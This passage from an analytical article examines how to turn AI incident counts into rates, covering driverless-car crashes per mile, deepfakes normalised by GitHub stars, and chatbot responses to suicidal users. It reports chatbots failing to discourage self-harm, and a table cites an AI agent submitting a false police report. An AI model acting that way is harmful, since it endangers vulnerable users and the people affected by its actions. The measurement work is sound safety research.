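Human readers clearly picked up when companies arrived and left, which the software had missed. Abraham and colleagues accept that this is different from a change in the underlying risk. Because they assume that cars don't get more dangerous, their analysis also can't show an increase in risk, which is the finding a regulator would most want to hear about. They did the reading themselves, already knowing what had happened to Cruise. An outside panel that had never seen the collision data would be a much better test. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that press counts can mislead than that experts can correct them.

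The researchers used California's mileage figures to calculate a rate for part of the period. The AIID had 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, when the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly while the monthly counts stayed roughly flat, which could mean that the cars became safer as they were used more. However, the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the incidents came from several states while the miles came only from California.

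### Deepfakes and a poor substitute for exposure

No one records how many deepfakes are made, since anonymous people can make them on their own computers. For their second case, Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID, from March 2017 to September 2025, and looked for a measure that might rise and fall with exposure. They counted the "stars", or bookmarks, that programmers had given to eight popular open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every two years, because old tools fall out of use. They also adjusted for the number of Google searches for "deepfake", as a measure of public attention.

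The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its long-term average for the remaining 43 months. The jump persisted when the researchers changed the rate at which stars lost weight and several other settings, so it is solid as a feature of the adjusted data. Whether the risk also jumped is much less certain, because stars are an imperfect measure of use. A fraudster who pays a website to clone a voice adds no stars, and a student who stars a face-swapping tool may never use it. Roop and FaceFusion, the two tools whose release Abraham and colleagues connect with the jump, both came out in 2023, a year or more after it.

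The weakness of stars as a substitute denominator is clearest in the last eight months of the data. The AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the whole period, yet the adjusted series fell almost to its average because the number of stars had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether the risk had declined or whether this was "simply the denominator outpacing the numerator". If hobbyists' enthusiasm doubled the number of stars, the adjusted rate of deepfake fraud would halve even if the number of victims stayed the same.

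The choice of phase was also partly a matter of judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 was endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues called it unmitigated in their main results, because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk in a lasting way. A government checking whether its policies were working would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which label it used.

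### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues are less ambitious and compare only two periods, asking whether harm grew faster than exposure, rather than assigning phases to a decade of incidents. McGregor is an author of this paper too.

The analyst first writes a question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. The first half of the question defines the denominator, which makes it hard to forget. For example, "How many chatbot suicides were there?" has no denominator, whereas "Among conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts, in how many does the chatbot fail to discourage self-harm per year?" has those conversations as its denominator.

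Next, the analyst estimates the harm and the exposure in each period from the best evidence available. The paper ranks evidence in four tiers:

1. A single authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as crash filings do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst declines to give an estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

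The incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true number of harms should be at least the number recorded. The two trends then place the question in one of four categories.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable. The categories do not indicate how large a harm is. A harm can be classed as "mitigating" while the number of victims grows every year, if use grows faster.

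In the main example, a language model searched the AIID for cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025 and estimated how many instances of harm each case involved. The total was two instances for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. A reader who accepted the lower estimate would conclude that harm had risen at least 5,000-fold.

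The researchers therefore built their own estimate. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, which grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had also published charts of how often its models responded badly in difficult test conversations about suicide. The researchers used these charts to infer a failure rate of about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

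| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Exposure rose faster than harm, so the case counts as "mitigating". To allow for error, the researchers varied the four estimates at random, by up to a factor of about 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. This gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent.

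The calculation shows how to make assumptions visible, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of how much its models improved. The number of conversations appears in both the harm and the exposure, so it largely cancels out of the ratio. The researchers applied OpenAI's reported improvement to every other chatbot, which they acknowledge could hide differences between products, such as the companion chatbots popular with teenagers. The failure rates come from deliberately difficult tests, so the true number of bad responses could be well below 4 million. The 0.15 percent is a single figure from October 2025, so the estimate cannot reflect any change in how often people confide in chatbots.

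Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, bad responses per month fell by roughly four fifths between July and December, because the failure rate dropped much faster than use grew. The yearly total still rose because of the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a reversal within a period.

Three other cases ended up unclassifiable. One was about wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. American journalists and campaigners document a handful of these arrests each year, and federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years. But nobody has a count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. The other two cases were about cyberattacks on financial firms and deepfake investment scams. The right denominator for both would be the number of attempts, including failed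 ones, but attackers don't publish that number and most targets never report failed attempts.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are the best candidate for an incident rate, because distance is easy to measure and operators already record it. Mengesha and colleagues covered the whole United States by taking crashes reported under the federal crash-reporting order and estimating the miles driven.

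| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Crashes almost doubled, but the crash rate fell by about 40 percent. Among the examples here, only these figures combine a legal duty to report the harm with a natural unit of exposure. The researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 percent.

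Even for driverless cars, the researchers had to estimate the number of miles driven, because the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. An industry association publishes running totals about once a year, and the last one ran to May 2025. For the rest of the year, the researchers used Waymo's announcements that it had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. They then had to guess Waymo's share of all driverless miles. They used the average of two figures, 49 percent from the association's data and 68 percent from Waymo's share of crash reports.

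Waymo's share is a guess, but the rate fell whether it was 68 percent or 49 percent. At 68 percent, the whole industry drove about 137 million miles in 2025 and the rate was 7.5. At 49 percent, the industry drove about 234 million miles and the rate was 4.4. A more serious doubt is that the regulator revised the reporting order in June 2025, in the middle of the second year, so part of the fall could reflect a change in which crashes companies had to report.

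The rate also depends heavily on who reports the incidents. The AIID's incidents gave 1.67 per million miles, less than a fifth of the federal figure for 2024. The periods and definitions differ, but most minor crashes clearly never make the news. Abraham and colleagues mention that American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing that with 5.4 doesn't show that driverless cars crash more than twice as often, because their operators must report scrapes for which most drivers would never call the police.

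### Which denominators developers could supply

AI developers have far better exposure data than outsiders do. A chatbot company can count its users and conversations, and a company that runs AI agents can count the tasks they attempt and the hours they run. Which count is the right denominator for an incident rate depends on the harm.

| Harm | A suitable denominator | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
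| A driverless taxi hits a cyclist | Miles driven | The operator |
| A chatbot encourages a suicidal user | Conversations about suicide | The developer, if it checks for them |
| An agent submits a false report to the police | Tasks that involve outside websites | The company that runs the agent |
| Software wrongly refuses a loan | Applications the software decided | The bank |
| Facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest | Searches by police | Each police force, if it keeps a log |
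| A deepfake scam takes someone's savings | Attempted scams | Nobody |

Total users would be the easiest figure to publish but often the least useful, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week would count the same as someone who confides in it every night. The number of conversations would be better, but some of the suicides that led to lawsuits followed thousands of messages, which a company might log as one conversation or as hundreds. A regulator would have to define the unit of use in advance, as it would have to define an incident.

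California's mileage rule is unusual in making companies report exposure. The incident-reporting laws require reports of what went wrong, but none of those covered so far appears to require figures on how much a system was used. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on them after they go on sale, and that the code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar provision. Neither provision sets a method, but either could become the basis for a standard usage figure. California's rule also has a gap, because it covers companies that are testing cars. If a company's miles stopped counting once it ran an ordinary taxi service, the denominator would shrink while the crashes continued.

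Companies that aren't required to publish exposure figures do so when it suits them. Waymo announces when its mileage reaches a round number. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but as of May 2026 Google had released no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Requiring companies to state the denominator with every incident report would cost them little, since they already collect most of these numbers to run their businesses. If they object that usage is a trade secret, a regulator could keep the raw figures confidential and publish only the rates.

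Even with a legal duty, the units would still change. A person in the 1850 census was much the same unit as a person in the 1840 census, but an hour of an AI agent's work may change within six months. Suppose an agent completes one task an hour and causes harm in one task out of 10,000. Its successor completes ten tasks an hour and causes harm in one out of 20,000. The new agent is half as likely to cause harm in each task, but its rate of harm per hour is five times as high.

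A change in what people use AI for can also raise the overall rate of harm, even if each use becomes safer. Suppose a chatbot causes one harm per million conversations about homework and 20 per million about medicine, and that a tenth of its conversations are about medicine and the rest are about homework. Its overall rate is 2.9 harms per million conversations. A year later both risks have halved, but medicine makes up four tenths of the conversations, so the overall rate has risen to 4.3 per million.

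| | Harms per million, homework | Harms per million, medicine | Medical share | Harms per million, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 20 | 10% | 2.9 |
| Second year | 0.5 | 10 | 40% | 4.3 |

The overall rate rises by almost half although both uses have become safer. Shattuck's committee made a similar mistake when it compared the burials of young Catholics with those of an older farming county. Mortality statisticians now avoid it by calculating a separate rate for each age group and applying those rates to one standard population. An AI regulator could do the same with uses instead of age groups. With the first year's mix of homework and medicine, the second year's overall rate would be 1.45, which correctly shows that the risk has halved.

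Comparing rates between years in this way would require companies to report exposure by type of use and by model version, as the census reports people by age. Even then, the method works only for uses that existed in both years. Unlike age groups, types of use change over time. Agents that fill in forms on other people's websites, for example, were rare until recently, so there would be no earlier rate to compare with their first one.
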